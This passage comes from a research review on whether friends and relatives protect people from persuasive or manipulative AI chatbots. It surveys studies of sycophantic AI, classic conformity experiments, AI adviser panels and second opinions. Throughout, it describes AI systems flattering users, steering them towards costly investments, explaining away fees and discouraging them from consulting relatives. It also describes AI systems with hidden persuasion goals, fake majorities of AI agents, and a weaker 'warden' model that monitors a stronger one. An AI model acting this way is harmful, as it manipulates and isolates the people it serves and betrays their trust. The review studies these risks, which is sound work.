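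The best evidence that ordinary AI use displaces human contact comes from a randomised experiment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for fourteen days interacted with more people in person, spent more time socialising and felt slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

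Most participants had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, not for company. Some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Such requests could help protect people, because people often bring up one thing while asking about another. A woman who asks her sister to look over a letter may also mention the fund. But Zhao and colleagues did not study whether people brought up doubtful offers, and deliberately avoiding AI for two weeks may change habits in ways that using it a little less would not.

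### Flattery and the feeling of having talked enough

Chatbots often agree with their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such flattery changes how people approach friends and relatives.

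In one experiment, 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally ask about it. They then discussed the problem with either a flattering AI, which agreed with them, or a neutral one. Those who talked to the flattering AI felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make the person they had named understand them.

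Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, there would be about a 57% chance that the one who talked to the flattering AI felt more strongly that they had talked enough. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. The researchers asked people what they expected of the next conversation but did not record whether that conversation took place.

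A longer experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups discussed personal problems with their chatbot in 12 sessions. By the end, users of the flattering AI were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

However, the flattering AI did not reduce the time people spent with others. This is consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who compared using AI with avoiding it, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared two styles of AI. Any chatbot may replace some conversations with people, whether it flatters or not. Flattery also did not make people less intellectually humble, so the experiment gives no sign that it made them less open to other opinions. The effects were no stronger among people with weaker social ties.

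An AI system could therefore make people less likely to consult anyone, even if it never told them to keep a secret. The woman might see her sister as often as before but feel that she had already talked the investment over. No one has measured how far this would lower c. If c fell from 0.4 to 0.3 in the worked example with 1,000 targets, about 20 more people would give in to the persuader.

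## How one dissenting voice weakens pressure to agree

Once a target has reached a companion, the companion's simplest response is to disagree with the persuader. Psychologists have studied such disagreement since the 1950s. In their experiments, a single dissenter, meaning someone present who openly did not go along with the persuader or the majority, often made people much less likely to give in. But many of those people were resisting a whole group, whereas someone using a chatbot usually faces one persuader.

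### Asch's line experiments

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which six to eight young men gave the same wrong answer in front of a student who did not know they had arranged it. The experimenter showed the group one card with a single line and another with three lines, only one of which was the same length as the first. Each man in turn said aloud which line matched. The task was easy, and people who did it without group pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

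Everyone gave the right answer on the first two rounds. The men working with Asch all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The student nearly always answered second to last, after hearing almost everyone else. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, added that the men had instructions not to argue with the student, look directly at him or act surprised at his answers. They therefore put pressure on him only through their own answers.

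The 123 students gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never did, while some did nearly every time. The error rate rose from 3.6% against one opponent to 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but larger groups, of up to 15, had little further effect.

Asch then gave the student a partner who answered correctly. Students with a partner made a quarter as many errors, or about 9%. They felt warmly towards the partner and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason for their independence. People may therefore underestimate how much a companion helped them, which is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask scam targets what protected them.

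In one version of the experiment, the partner answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 students made no errors in those rounds. He then joined the majority, and the students began to give in about as often as those who had never had a partner. When he instead left the room for an appointment, errors rose less. A friend who comes to agree with the persuader may therefore do more harm than one who is unavailable.

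Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's basic experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Five assistants gave unanimous wrong answers on six of ten rounds, and participants made errors 33% of the time, close to Asch's result. The assistants also influenced answers to political questions. When they all said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the assistants all said the opposite. The replication confirms that a unanimous group creates pressure to agree, but it did not include a dissenter, so it doesn't test whether one would weaken that pressure.

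### Peers who refuse an order

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962, the pressure came from one person in authority. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks in a supposed study of learning. The volunteers did not know that the shocks were fake and the man was an actor.

*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) reports a version of his obedience experiment in which the volunteer worked beside two actors who posed as fellow volunteers and refused to continue. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the figures from all the versions. In the standard version, 25 of 40 volunteers (62.5%) went on to the maximum shock, compared with 4 of 40 (10%) when the two peers refused. Peers who urged the volunteer to obey made much less difference, raising the number from 25 to 29.

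In another version, one experimenter told the volunteer to stop while a second said to continue, and 4 of 20 volunteers went on to the maximum. A woman whose chatbot and financial adviser disagree is in a similar position.

Milgram's volunteers are in one way a better model for chatbot users than Asch's students, since they faced a single source of pressure. But they could hear the man screaming in the next room, which gave them a strong reason to stop even before anyone else refused. The woman with the investment chatbot has no such warning. Milgram also used two peers who refused, so the effect of a single peer is less clear.

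### Social safety and information

A dissenter might make disagreement socially safer, because the person no longer stands out alone. A dissenter might also help by supplying information, either about the right answer or simply that the majority can be wrong. Macmillan's *Conformity*, part of a psychology textbook, similarly distinguishes between conforming out of a desire for acceptance and conforming out of a desire to be correct.

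One of Asch's variations suggests that social safety matters. The majority chose a moderately wrong line, and the dissenter chose one that was even further off. His answer didn't help students identify the right line, yet their errors fell to 9%, about the same as with a correct partner. Allen and Levine (1971) used a dissenter with obviously poor eyesight, who wore thick glasses and said he had trouble making out the lines. According to Macmillan, conformity still fell, although the dissenter could offer little evidence about the lines.

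Neither experiment rules out the possibility that the dissenter helps by providing information. Even a plainly wrong dissenter shows that people in the room can misjudge the lines and that nobody punishes disagreement. The dissenter's answer also matters. In another variation, the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one that was wrong but closer. Errors fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining ones were moderate, like the dissenter's. Students could disagree with the majority without being alone by making a smaller mistake. A sister who advises putting only half the money into a bad fund might have the same effect.

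When Asch interviewed the students afterwards, some said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Others had not wanted to spoil the results, or had feared that their different answers revealed a defect they had to hide. Franzen and Mader later paid half their participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and errors in that half fell to 25%. Some of the unpaid participants had therefore probably given answers they did not believe, but most of the group's effect remained even with payment.

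A more direct test compares people who answer aloud with people who hear the same group but answer in private. If conformity disappears in private, social pressure probably caused it. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out two weaknesses in the usual design. The design tests different people in each condition, and in the private condition the participant is the only one who answers privately, which could itself affect their response.

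The peers who refused in Milgram's experiment could have influenced the volunteer in both ways. They gave the volunteer company in refusing, and they showed that refusing was possible and that someone else thought the shocks were wrong.

A companion who knows nothing about investments can still make it easier to say no to a pushy seller, but would need information to correct a false belief about a fund.

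### An AI agent that will not be persuaded

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba divided 480 people in Japan into four groups of 120. An AI persuader argued for regular, balanced meals over five rounds of text chat. One group chatted only with the persuader. In the other three, a second AI agent, Yuu, joined the chat and began by expressing doubts. Yuu was persuaded in the third round in two of these groups and was never persuaded in the other.

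Two of the groups also had a friendly chat with Yuu before the persuader arrived. The table compares each group's attitude change, on a five-point scale, with that of people who faced the persuader alone. The figures for the two groups in which Yuu came to agree with the persuader were calculated by subtraction from the differences Sasaki and Inaba report.

| What Yuu did | Friendly chat first | Difference from facing the persuader alone | Statistically significant |
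|---|---|---|---|
| Came to agree | Yes | 0.27 points more change | No |
| Came to agree | No | 0.16 points less change | No |
| Kept disagreeing | Yes | 0.36 points less change | Yes |

The reduction of 0.36 points is equivalent to about one person in three ending up a full point lower. After a friendly chat, people changed their attitudes 0.63 points more if Yuu came to agree than if Yuu kept disagreeing. But people were not clearly easier to persuade with an agreeing Yuu than alone. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a sceptical companion protects people than that a companion who endorses the offer makes them easier to persuade.

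The timing of the effect fits the idea that people were responding to Yuu. After the conversation, participants rated how far they had accepted the argument at each point. In the groups where Yuu switched from doubt to agreement in the third round, acceptance jumped in that round. In the first two rounds, while Yuu was still doubtful, acceptance was lower than among people who faced the persuader alone.

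It is less clear why Yuu's doubts had this effect. Yuu both withheld agreement and raised objections, so participants gained an ally and some counterarguments. The objections weakened the persuasion even though the researchers had instructed Yuu to object in ways that would help the persuader argue more effectively. Researchers could separate the two mechanisms by comparing an agent that says only that it is not convinced with one that also gives reasons.

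Everyone who met a persistently doubtful Yuu had the friendly chat first, and nobody who faced the persuader alone had one. So the experiment also cannot show whether a doubter needs to be friendly to have an effect, or how much of the difference came from the extra chat.

Participants reported their usual eating habits before the conversation and, afterwards, how they would like to eat, so the scores measure intentions rather than actual changes in diet. The advice was also sound, so Yuu's persistent doubts made people less inclined to eat well without protecting them from any harm.

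### When AI advisers disagree with one another

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) examined dissent within panels of AI advisers. Their experiments involved 348 people in Japan, 260 of whom took part in the main comparison of panels with one, three or five advisers. Each person answered one of three questions about 50 cases: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. For each case, they made a prediction, read the advisers' predictions and reasons, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for people's first predictions.

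The table shows how often people with five advisers switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Task | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenting adviser clearly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks. In the income task, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

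In the reoffending task, however, less switching came with less accurate decisions. People who had started with a wrong answer accepted a correct majority's advice 68% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 35% when one adviser disagreed. Among all cases in which the person and the majority initially disagreed, the share of correct final answers fell from 67% with a unanimous panel to 37% with one dissenter.

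In the panels of three, a dissenting adviser reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. In the dating task, when the majority was wrong and people had started with the right answer, they kept it 65% of the time with a dissenter and 32% without one. When the majority was right and people had started with a wrong answer, they accepted the correction 37% of the time with a dissenter and 59% without one. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

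People may also have had a good reason to trust unanimous panels more. Even without social pressure, five matching predictions are stronger evidence than four against one. Tsuchiya and Baba also let splits arise wherever the advisers happened to disagree, which is more likely in difficult cases, instead of assigning them at random.

A simple calculation shows how much stronger. Suppose that the advisers make their mistakes independently, each is right 70% of the time, and the person, who is right 64% of the time, disagrees with the majority. Each adviser on the majority side multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.7/0.3, and each adviser on the other side divides them by the same amount. The person's own contrary view multiplies the odds by 0.36/0.64. For a panel split four to one, the odds are

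(0.7/0.3)³ × (0.36/0.64) ≈ 7.1

so the majority has about an 88% chance of being right. The chance is about 97% for a unanimous panel and 57% for a panel split three to two. Real advisers often share mistakes, and these ones had learned from the same data, so the true chances with a large majority are probably lower.

On these assumptions, one dissenter should have lowered people's trust only a little, yet switching in the reoffending task fell by 29 percentage points. People may have given the dissenter too much weight, or recognised that the case was hard.

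When panels of five split three to two, people were no more accurate than they had been before reading any advice, and their confidence fell in two of the three tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too much conflicting information. But a panel so evenly split contains little useful information, so even a person who weighed it perfectly would have gained little. Adding more advisers generally did not help much. Panels of three led to more accurate decisions than a single adviser in the income and dating tasks, but panels of five did not clearly do so in any task.

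### A single persuader instead of a crowd

Asch's dissenter was powerful because he broke a unanimous majority, but a person alone with a chatbot faces no majority. Asch's students almost always trusted their own eyes when only one person contradicted them. A chatbot can persuade on its own because its users often cannot tell for themselves what is true. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an always-wrong adviser still persuaded 61% of students on a question they felt unsure about.

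People also seem to feel little social pressure from AI advisers. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether the AI had pressured them or seemed pushy, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was between 1.1 and 1.6 for every task and panel size. These advisers gave their reasons only once, without pressing, so a chatbot built to sell might score higher. If ordinary chatbots exert as little pressure, a companion will help more by supplying information, such as telling the woman on the investment website about the fee, than by making refusal feel safe.

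Social safety probably matters more in romance-baiting scams, where saying no may mean losing someone the target has come to love. It could also matter when a persuader uses many AI agents. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that because AIs are easy to copy, someone could create an artificial majority to steer people. A chat group of apparently satisfied investors, all run by software, would closely resemble the group in Asch's experiment, and one friend who openly doubted them might greatly weaken the pressure to agree.

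To offer similar protection against a persuasive AI, a friend would have to be there when the person decides. The partner in Asch's experiment sat in the room and answered on every round, so the students didn't have to think of consulting him. If only four in ten students had had a partner, the overall error rate would have fallen from about 37% to about 26%, rather than to the 9% seen when every student had one.

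None of these experiments tested a dissenter whom the participant already trusted. Asch's students sometimes knew members of the majority, especially at one small college, but he did not control for this. The participants in Bern faced strangers, and Franzen and Mader leave open whether group pressure is stronger among friends or whether friends find it easier to disagree. In the AI experiments, the dissenter was itself an AI. Tsuchiya and Baba gave some advisers human faces, names and a conversational style, but people followed them about as often as the advisers without these features. Experiments in which human peers give second opinions on AI advice come closer to testing a trusted companion.

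## Second opinions and group discussion when the AI is wrong

When someone asks a friend about a chatbot's recommendation, the friend's answer is a second piece of advice to weigh against the first. Psychologists have studied for decades how people weigh advice, and recent experiments have included an AI as one of the advisers. Some of these also include other people, who give second opinions or join a discussion, so they resemble the two sisters' situation more closely than Asch's line experiments do. But the AI in these experiments is only mistaken; it has no goal and does not try to persuade anyone.

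### How people weigh advice

Much of this research uses what psychologists call the judge-adviser set-up. One person, the judge, makes a first judgement, receives advice and then makes a final judgement. When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose the woman with the investment chatbot first plans to put $2,000 into the fund. The chatbot recommends $10,000, and she settles on $6,000. The weight of its advice is (6,000 − 2,000) / (10,000 − 2,000) = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the chatbot and 1 if she did exactly as it recommended. People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion, according to a summary of this research in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025).

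With a second adviser, each piece of advice pulls on the first judgement separately. If the sister says to invest nothing, and the woman gives her the same weight of 0.5, the result is

2,000 + 0.5 × (10,000 − 2,000) + 0.5 × (0 − 2,000) = 5,000

The woman trusts her sister as much as the chatbot, but her sister's advice saved her only $1,000 because it was close to what she had originally planned. The sister would help much more if her objection also made the woman doubt the chatbot. If the weight the woman gives the chatbot fell to 0.25, she would invest $3,000.

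This measure doesn't suit yes-or-no decisions, where a person either switches or doesn't. For those, researchers usually measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

### Second opinions on every decision

Lu and colleagues tested whether second opinions make people doubt an AI specifically when it is wrong. In their first experiment, 428 online workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model's answer appeared beside every review, and 15 of the 20 answers were right. A control group saw only the AI's answer. Three other groups also saw an answer from a peer, another online worker who had judged the same reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers. These three groups differed in how often their peers agreed with the AI.

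Peers reduced over-reliance on the AI by about 12 percentage points even in the group where they agreed with it most often, but they also raised under-reliance in that group by about 6 points. Over-reliance fell further when peers disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy did not clearly change in any group.

The 12-point benefit is twice the 6-point harm, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Over 20 reviews, the peers prevented about 0.6 mistakes on the five where the AI was wrong and caused about 0.9 on the 15 where it was right. If the two effects were the same with other AI models, second opinions like these would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. Lu and colleagues also suspect the benefit depends on how good the AI is.

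The peers were not very good at the task. Lu and colleagues report how often each set of peers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, and the figures below follow from those rates.

| Peers | Agreed with the AI | Were right themselves | AI was right when they disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 57% |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 73% |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 74% |

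The AI was right on 75% of all reviews, so an objection from a low-agreement peer contained almost no information. Yet these peers reduced reliance on the AI the most. Even when a high-agreement peer objected, the AI was more likely to be right than the peer. Someone who had not read the reviews would have scored best by always siding with the AI.

More generally, suppose an AI is right with probability a. A friend's bare objection makes it more likely than not that the AI is wrong only if

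(chance she objects when the AI is wrong) / (chance she objects when it is right) > a / (1 − a)

For this AI the right-hand side is 3, and the high-agreement peers reached a ratio of only 2.25. For an AI that is right nine times in ten, a friend would have to be more than nine times as likely to object to bad advice as to good. For a chatbot whose recommendations are bad three times in four, any ratio above one third is enough, so even a friend who objects at random, with a ratio of 1, is worth heeding. How much the sister helps therefore depends partly on the chatbot, and she is in a much stronger position against a sales bot with a hidden fee than against an honest model.

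The experiment is limited because the participants rushed. They spent about five to eight seconds on each decision, too little to properly read reviews of 280 to 300 words. Many probably used agreement between the two answers as a shortcut, as Lu and colleagues suspect. A woman deciding what to do with her savings has more reason to think, although a chatbot could rush her too by setting a deadline.

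### Whether it matters who gives the second opinion

In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants believed the second opinions came from another worker and others believed they came from another AI model. The opinions were the same peer judgements in both cases, and the label made no clear difference to how people used them. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and in two of those groups accuracy was significantly lower than among people who saw only the AI's answer.

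This fits other research. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments* summarizes that research as showing that people use advice about equally whether it comes from a person or a machine. Expertise seems to matter more. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated three kinds of advice on someone else's money problem. They rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures. They found advice in the style of an online community easier to read than the AI's and less likely to mislead a beginner, but less knowledgeable, and they didn't trust it more than the AI's.

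Anonymous workers and online communities are poor substitutes for a trusted companion, such as a sister. Lu and colleagues note that people may respond quite differently to second opinions from someone they know and trust, and that participants in their study could not choose whose opinion they saw.

### Second opinions on request

In the first two experiments, second opinions appeared whether or not participants wanted them. In the third, with 336 people, some participants could press a button to see the peer's answer. This is closer to everyday life, where friends usually give their opinion only when asked.

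Only about 37% of people who had the button ever pressed it, although it took only one click. Those who did used it on fewer than half the reviews, so on average people with the button saw a second opinion on only about one review in six. These were workers trying to finish quickly, so we can't use this figure to estimate how often people consult a relative about their savings. But it shows that making advice easy to get is not enough to make most people ask for it.

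Participants who requested a second opinion at least once did better only when the opinions came from high-agreement peers. Lu and colleagues compared the 31 participants in this group with control participants who had no button for requesting opinions but were similar in age, education and other characteristics. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among the controls, and under-reliance was not significantly higher. Accuracy was 73% compared with 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 44 who requested opinions from low-agreement peers, over-reliance was lower but under-reliance was higher, as in the first experiment.

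Asking may work better because people ask at more useful moments. Participants requested opinions slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% of reviews compared with 47% in the high-agreement group), though this difference could be due to chance. The benefit could also be a selection effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the button but participants chose whether to press it. Matching them on age and education can't remove a difference in, say, how sceptical they already were. Among everyone who had the button, including those who never used it, over-reliance did not fall significantly and under-reliance rose.

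If the first explanation is right, a sister the woman with the chatbot calls when something feels odd would help her more than one who comments on everything. That sister would help less against a persuader that avoids seeming odd.

### Groups that side with the machine

A friend can also talk the decision through with the person instead of only giving an opinion. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people who worked alone with 233 who worked in 92 groups of two or three. Everyone read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the predictions of COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used for this purpose. Group members were strangers who talked by text chat and had to agree on each prediction.

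| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Correct final answers | 55% | 58% |

Discussion made people follow the AI, COMPAS, more often, whether or not it was right. The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals was small enough to be due to chance. COMPAS was right on only 57% of the profiles, so groups lost nearly as much by accepting its wrong predictions as they gained by accepting its correct ones. If it had been wrong every time, the same tendency to follow it would have made groups 15 points less accurate than individuals.

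The chat logs suggest how this happened. Many groups began by discussing the AI's prediction, which may have anchored the rest of the discussion. Some members cited it to support their own view, and others reposted it so that nobody forgot it. Groups also used it to settle disagreements, as when one participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

A tiebreaker is most useful when people are unsure and have to agree, and both were true of these groups. In a pilot study without the AI, people were right about these defendants only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Two sisters discussing a fund don't have to decide together, so one can go on disagreeing and the other can put off investing.

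Groups sometimes rejected a wrong prediction, and when they did, they were more confident than people who did so alone (4.09 compared with 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suggest that this happened when one member was sure the AI was wrong. In one group, a member said that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. Another objected that it was only the defendant's second offence and that the first had been as a juvenile, which persuaded the rest. If this explanation is right, a friend with a definite reason to object protects the person, but one who is equally unsure may make the AI more persuasive.

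Groups whose members thought differently from one another followed the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for more uniform groups. The researchers measured thinking style by how far race and the seriousness of the charge had affected each person's earlier predictions. The varied groups were no more accurate, and there were only 13 of them, compared with 79 uniform ones. A group counted as varied only if every member's style clashed with every other member's. This is a harder test for three people than for two, so most of the varied groups were probably pairs, and they might have relied less on the AI because they had fewer members.

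### An artificial devil's advocate

Groups can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the option they favour. The role is awkward because dissent is most effective when the dissenter means it, and people who only act the part can feel that they are risking their place in the group. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date.

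The experiment used the same kind of task, predicting whether someone would reoffend, with 350 people in 120 groups. This time everyone made a prediction alone before seeing the AI's, and the majority decided, so groups no longer needed a tiebreaker. The devil's advocate came in four versions. It challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view, and either raised three objections at the start or joined in throughout. A control group had no devil's advocate.

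Only the version that challenged the AI and kept responding to people's arguments produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about 7 percentage points for right-or-wrong answers. It could be a fluke, because the comparison included four versions and the p-value was 0.047, just inside the usual threshold. The researchers also found no clear change in how often groups followed the AI's wrong predictions, the change that would matter most for protection.

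Groups with this devil's advocate had the highest accuracy, yet their members rated their own performance and their teamwork lowest. A friend who keeps raising objections may likewise leave the person feeling that the conversation went badly, even if the decision improved. If so, the person may not go back to that friend for the next decision.

### Teams that answer before they see the AI

COMPAS and the film-review model gave answers without reasons. Newer studies have used AI advisers that explain their answers, and asked people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

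In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 students in Italy 19 logic puzzles. Twenty-two students worked alone and the rest worked in groups of four. The students believed they were consulting a chatbot, but the researchers had written its answers and explanations in advance. The first nine answers were right, to build trust, and six of the last ten were wrong.

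Groups accepted the AI's wrong answers less often than individuals did. Groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer ended with 75% of the puzzles right, and groups that saw the answer first ended with 79%. Individuals got 69% right, about the same as the AI's 68%. There were only six groups, so none of these accuracy figures is precise.

In Natali and colleagues' study, some groups talked before seeing the AI's answer, and this discussion reduced their errors from 38 to 32. Seeing the answer, with another minute to discuss it, then reduced them to about 19. Most of the improvement therefore came after the AI's advice, although the extra minute may also have helped. This casts some doubt on the study's conclusion that talking to peers improves performance more than anything else.

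Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people with much more experience of the task. They ran a quiz tournament in which 23 seasoned trivia players, in nine teams, competed alongside 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. This is the judge-adviser set-up, with a whole team as the judge.

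By the researchers' count, the teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of cases, and missed 3.9% of their chances to swap a wrong answer for a right one. These rates can't be compared directly with the 68% over-reliance that Chiang and colleagues found among the groups predicting reoffending, because that figure includes every case in which a group ended up sharing the AI's mistake, even if its members would have made the same mistake without the AI.

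Agreement from an AI caused more trouble than persuasion did. When one of the two AIs repeated the team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. The strongest teams were especially prone to this, probably because they were too sure of their first answers. If someone already leans towards a bad investment, a companion such as a sister could have the same effect just by saying that she had thought the same.

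Teams were also slow to stop trusting bad AIs. In another part of the game, an AI teammate could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could lose points for the team. Teams could silence their AIs, and eight of the nine scored more by doing so than if they had left them active. But 73% of the decisions to silence an AI came later than the ideal moment, when it might already have lost points. People have less chance to learn this way from a scam, because the first mistake can cost them most of their savings.

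One result suggests that companions help more when they give reasons. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues in the question. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments* found that advice influenced people whether or not it came with a justification. This may be because people can check a quiz answer against the clues but have nothing comparable for checking a moral judgement.

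### When discussion finds the right answer

Discussion helped the students with their logic puzzles but not the groups predicting reoffending. Older research on groups without any AI suggests why.

In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a well-known logic problem. In its usual form, people see four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to pick the cards that could disprove the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

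Only 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. The groups did not succeed merely because one member already knew the answer. If each member has a 9% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one person in a group of six does so is

1 − 0.91⁶ ≈ 0.43

So even if every solver had persuaded the rest of their group, only about 43% of groups would have succeeded. Some groups must have worked out an answer that no member would have found alone. Gor and colleagues similarly found that in 5.5% of their cases, teams reached the right answer although neither they nor their AIs had started with it.

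Logic problems suit discussion because anyone can recognize the right answer once someone explains it. Nobody could prove to the others that a defendant would reoffend. Without proof, a group can still gain by pooling its members' guesses, but only if those guesses are better than chance. When each person is right 47.5% of the time, as in the pilot study, a majority vote among three people who judge independently is right only about 46% of the time.

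Spotting a lie falls between the two. In *Group Discussion Improves Lie Detection* (2015), Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley showed people recordings of speakers who were lying or telling the truth. People judging alone were right about 54% of the time, while groups of three who talked it over were right about 62% of the time. A majority vote of three people judging independently with 54% accuracy would be right only about 56% of the time, so most of the gain came from discussion. Groups were better mainly at catching the lies, which is encouraging for anyone who suspects a scam.

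But everyone in those groups had watched the same recording, while the sister normally hears only the woman's account of the chatbot. She and the woman would probably have to read the conversation together to get the benefit that Klein and Epley measured. Even in those groups, the gain was 8 points over a rate barely above chance.

Discussion can also push people further in the direction they already lean. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and the other mostly conservative. In ten groups, each from a single city, they discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. In nearly every group, members' views became more extreme and more alike.

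Friends tend to resemble one another, so a target's friends may share the hopes that make an offer attractive. The swimming coach with the scammer's cheque got the same bad advice from his girlfriend and his other friends. A friend with a different outlook, or one who knew something about banking, would have been more useful to him than another who thought the same way.

For the woman with the investment chatbot, this research suggests asking questions whose answers can be checked. Whether a fund is good is nearly as hard to settle as whether a defendant will reoffend, but either sister can look up what the fund charges and how it has done over ten years, and show the other.

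### From a mistaken AI to a persuasive one

Unlike all these advisers, a persuasive chatbot can advise again after a friend has given a second opinion. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the second opinion appeared beside the AI's answer, and the AI could not respond to it. But the woman may go back to the chatbot and repeat what her sister told her. The chatbot can then explain away the fee, or warn her that relatives often mean well but know little about investing.

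The AI may also argue better than the friend, especially if the friend says only that something feels wrong. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, described earlier, people found the chatbot more convincing than a human adviser. One likely reason is that the chatbot gave more facts, and stated its opinion and justified its recommendation more often.

On the other hand, a friend can spot manipulation more easily than honest mistakes. An honest model's mistakes on film reviews follow no obvious pattern, and its critics were often wrong too. A chatbot that steers every customer towards one expensive fund makes the same bad recommendation each time, so a sister only needs to notice the fund's high fee to see what is wrong with the advice.

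No experiment seems to have let people talk to other people during or after an AI's attempt to persuade them. The closest evidence is on whether people with more social support are harder to manipulate. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated the options in a financial or an emotional dilemma before and after talking to either a manipulative or a neutral AI. The manipulative AIs had a clear effect. Participants' level of social support did not significantly predict their susceptibility in either of two analyses, and the estimates pointed in opposite directions.

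This result provides little evidence about what a friend could do if asked, because participants talked to the AI alone. Supportive friends could have helped only through some lasting effect, such as greater confidence or a habit of imagining what a friend would say, and the experiment showed no sign of one. If companions do protect people from a persuasive AI, they probably have to hear about the conversation first.

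Researchers could directly test whether a friend protects people from a persuasive AI by modifying an existing experiment. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants did a task alone, discussed it by text for ten minutes in a group of three, and then did it alone again. Some groups included one or two AI teammates instructed to be supportive or contrarian, and the human members did not know that any teammate might be AI. Researchers could replace the contrarian AI with one that argues for a particular bad choice, and have each participant bring a friend. A random half of the participants would discuss the choice with both the AI and the friend, and the rest with only the AI.

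Such a trial would not need to be very large. If the AI persuaded half the people who faced it alone, and a friend's presence reduced that to 40%, about 385 participants in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited about nine times as many people in total for their persuasion experiments. Finding participants who can each bring a friend would be harder, but it would let the trial measure the effect of someone they trust.

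## Whether a companion recognises manipulation or is persuaded too

A companion who hears about a doubtful offer in time still has to see what is wrong with it. Pointing out one hidden fee or unreasonable request may be enough, and a helper much less capable than the AI could do that. The companion doesn't have to out-argue the AI, which would be harder, since AI systems have changed more minds than champion debaters. Listening for lies may not help much, because people do little better than chance at it.

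### A weaker AI that warns the user

Wachowiak and colleagues tested this idea with an AI model as the helper. They recruited 120 people online, and each made four decisions while chatting with an AI system. The system had a hidden goal in two of the decisions, chosen at random, and gave honest help in the other two. Some participants had a warden, a second AI model that could warn them after each of the system's messages but could not block or change the messages. The chat system was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

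Without a warden, participants made the choice the persuader wanted 65.4% of the time. With one, they did so 30.4% of the time.

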